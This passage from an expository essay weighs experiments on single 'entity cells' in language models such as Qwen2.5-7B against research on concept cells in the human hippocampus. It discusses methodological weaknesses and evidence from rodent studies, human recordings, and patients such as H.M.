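The score is higher for units that respond strongly and consistently. A unit with an average *z* of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2 and 20 if it is 5. For 198 of the 200 entities, the best unit was in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28. This fits evidence that early layers combine the pieces of a name into a representation of what it refers to.

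The score has three weaknesses. It squares the average, so a unit that is consistently *less* active than usual can score as well as one that responds. It does not compare entities, so a unit that responded equally to every politician could be the top choice for each of them. And Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a unit can score highly because its two values happen to be close. A unit with *z* values of 3.0 and 3.1 scores about 186, while one with values of 10 and 14 scores only 72. Among more than half a million units, many will have two similar values by chance.

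The score alone cannot establish selectivity, so the results need the later tests. To silence a cell, the researchers multiplied its activity by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and the lower end is recall for unfamiliar names. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. They then tested all 200 candidates, counting a cell as passing if silencing it caused a substantial loss for the matching entity without a general breakdown of the model. Of these, 131 passed, including 26 of 48 for people and 56 of 82 for places.

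To test sufficiency, they took questions about those 131 entities and replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's state at X to the average for all entities and then activated the cell for the right entity. They counted an answer as correct if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly when given the real name, and they used only those 109. It answered 63.3% of them correctly when the right cell was activated, and 1.8% when another entity's cell was activated or when the average state was used alone.

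The control with the wrong cell shows that strong activation alone does not produce right answers. The 109 questions covered 79 entities. Under these conditions, activating a single cell was enough for 41 of those entities, which is about half of the 79 and about a fifth of the original 200. Activating several cells helped with only one more entity. The other 52 entities that passed the suppression test were excluded because the model did not already know the answers.

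The same unit was usually the top choice for different spellings of Obama's name, for the FBI and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. This is similar to the invariance of concept cells. But some units may respond to a word in a name instead of an identity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a unit, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The researchers recorded activity at the end of the name, and the names in each pair end with the same word. The last word does not always decide the unit, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. Michelle Obama would therefore be a harder control for Barack Obama's unit than Trump is.

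### What the entity-cell experiments leave open

Multiplying a cell's activity by −3 changes the model more than removing the cell would. If the cell normally contributes 10 units of activity in some direction, removing it reduces the contribution to 0, while the experiment takes it to −30, a change four times as large. The model may never reach such a state in normal use, and pushing it away from Obama could make it fail even if it has other ways of recognising him. The range of factors includes 0, which is equivalent to removal, but the large loss for Obama comes from the negative end. The suppression test is therefore good evidence that the cell can influence recall of these facts, but weaker evidence that the model needs it.

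The activation test makes success easier in other ways. The researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average state, and reported the best one. Luck alone cannot explain the result, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would produce a success only about 15% of the time. But a single strength for all entities would probably work less well, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. The test also starts from an average entity, which already represents X as some well-known thing, so the cell only has to indicate which one.

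Counting first tokens can also give credit for a wrong answer. If the right answer is "New York", the model passes even if its full answer would be "New Zealand". This affects all conditions, so it cannot explain why the right cell did so much better than the wrong one, but it may make the cell appear to recover more knowledge than it does.

The largest limitation is that results were less clear in the other models. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked cell was the same as in the original model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. But this model was trained from the original's weights, so the match shows that the cells survive further training, not that other models develop them. Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, had many candidate cells in its early layers, but changing them had weaker and noisier effects. Models from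 other families did even less well. In the table, an entity passes the activation test if activating up to five of its cells raised the probability of the right answer enough, both in absolute terms and relative to the controls.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
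| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

OLMo's cells passed the activation test about as often as Qwen's (62% compared with 57%). But suppressing OLMo's Obama cell also reduced recall about Trump, so the effect was less specific. In these four models, the top cell was the same for different forms of a name only 30% to 50% of the time.

If entity cells were the natural way for a language model to store facts about a person, we would expect to find them in most models. They may instead depend on the training data or on details of the architecture, or the other models may use small groups of units that a search for single cells would miss.

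Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points, which lead the model to a representation of the entity from which later layers retrieve facts. They do not claim that the cells store the facts themselves. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think concept cells in the hippocampus play a similar role, pointing to details stored in the neocortex. Yona and colleagues' account also leaves Plaut and McClelland's question open, because a single unit could identify Obama even if knowledge of him lies in the connections of thousands of other units.

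### Why nobody has run these tests on concept cells

Nobody appears to have silenced or activated an identified concept cell in a person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers can do to memory in humans, macaques, rodents and language models. It lists selective manipulation of an identified memory state as possible in rodents and language models, but not yet demonstrated with high precision in humans or macaques.

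Even with the right equipment, researchers would probably learn little from silencing one concept cell. Millions of neurons probably respond to Aniston, so a patient who lost one would probably still recognise her, whether the cells were redundant copies or parts of a distributed code. To learn more, researchers would have to silence a large share of these cells without affecting neighbouring ones. Activating one cell would be more informative if the patient then thought of Aniston, but researchers would again learn little if the patient did not.

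Rodent experiments come closest to what is needed. Researchers label the neurons that are active while an animal learns something, and later activate or silence that group. In 2012, activating such a group in the hippocampus made animals recall a fear memory, and in 2014 researchers changed whether a memory of a place was unpleasant or pleasant. These experiments show that activating a selected group of neurons can bring back a learned reaction, but they cannot show that one cell is enough. Rodents also can't report whom or what they are thinking of.

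### Patients who control their own cells

*On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (Cerf et al., 2010) tested a related question in the reverse direction, whether thinking can change how cells fire. Cerf and colleagues recorded cells that responded to particular pictures, then showed the patient two of the pictures superimposed. The patient tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it, while a computer made each picture clearer or fainter according to how the cells fired. Patients succeeded in most trials.

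The experiment shows that people can change the firing of such cells by deciding what to attend to, even when a competing picture is on the screen. It does not show that the firing causes the patient to think of anything, because the patients rather than the researchers controlled the cells, and the firing affected the picture only because the computer connected them. The lamp in Thomas and French's food-serving machine could have controlled a screen in the same way without affecting the food.

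### Stimulating one cell or many

In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) tested whether one neuron can affect behaviour. They trained rats to lick in response to electrical stimulation of the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. When the researchers made a single neuron there fire, the rats licked slightly more often than without stimulation.

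This result counts against the view that the activity of one neuron is always too small to matter. It does not show that the neuron represented anything, because the rats reported only that something had happened. The rats had also learned to watch for such signals, and the neurons were in a sensory area of the rat brain, which differs from the human hippocampus in location and function.

In people, researchers stimulate the brain with electrodes that affect many neurons at once. Salehjahromi and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which stimulating the entorhinal area improved memory and a 2016 study in which stimulating the hippocampus and entorhinal region impaired it. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in the place, timing and frequency of stimulation, the task, and the state of the brain.

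Either result shows that the region contributes to memory, but neither can be traced to concept cells. Suppose the current reaches 10,000 neurons. At the average sparseness that Magyar and Collins's data imply, about 30 of them would respond to Aniston, and the current would reach the other 9,970 as well. An effect on memory might come from any of these cells, or from disrupting the timing of the whole network.

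### Removing the region altogether

The most drastic test came when surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy, before anyone knew how important the region was for memory. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga's review, H.M. could no longer form new memories of events after the operation and lost some memories from before it. Yet he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Later work attributed his slight difficulties on those tests to damage beyond the region, in the front of the temporal lobe.

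His older memories were also incomplete. He knew he had once had a birthday party, but not where it took place or who came. Other people with damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty imagining future or fictional scenes, which also involves combining people, places and things.

H.M.'s case is the best evidence that the brain can recognise familiar things without the concept cells of the medial temporal lobe. This fits the late responses of these cells and the theory that they serve memory. But the surgeons removed broadly responsive neurons, interneurons and connections along with any concept cells, so his memory loss does not show which of these were necessary for memory. His case also does not count against grandmother cells in the visual cortex, where Bowers's hypothesis would put them, because the operation left that area in place.

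In semantic dementia, the front of the temporal lobe gradually degenerates, and patients lose their knowledge of what things are while their memory for events remains relatively good. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also report experiments in which magnetic pulses briefly disrupted that area in healthy volunteers. The volunteers did worse on tasks that depend on meaning but not on other tasks.

Damage to one area mainly affects memory for events, and damage to the other mainly affects general knowledge, a pattern neuroscientists call a *double dissociation*. This pattern rules out the possibility that one kind of task is simply harder and suffers from any brain damage. But these areas contain many millions of neurons. To show that a group of concept cells serves its own concept, researchers would need to find the same pattern for two groups, such as the cells for Aniston and those for Berry.
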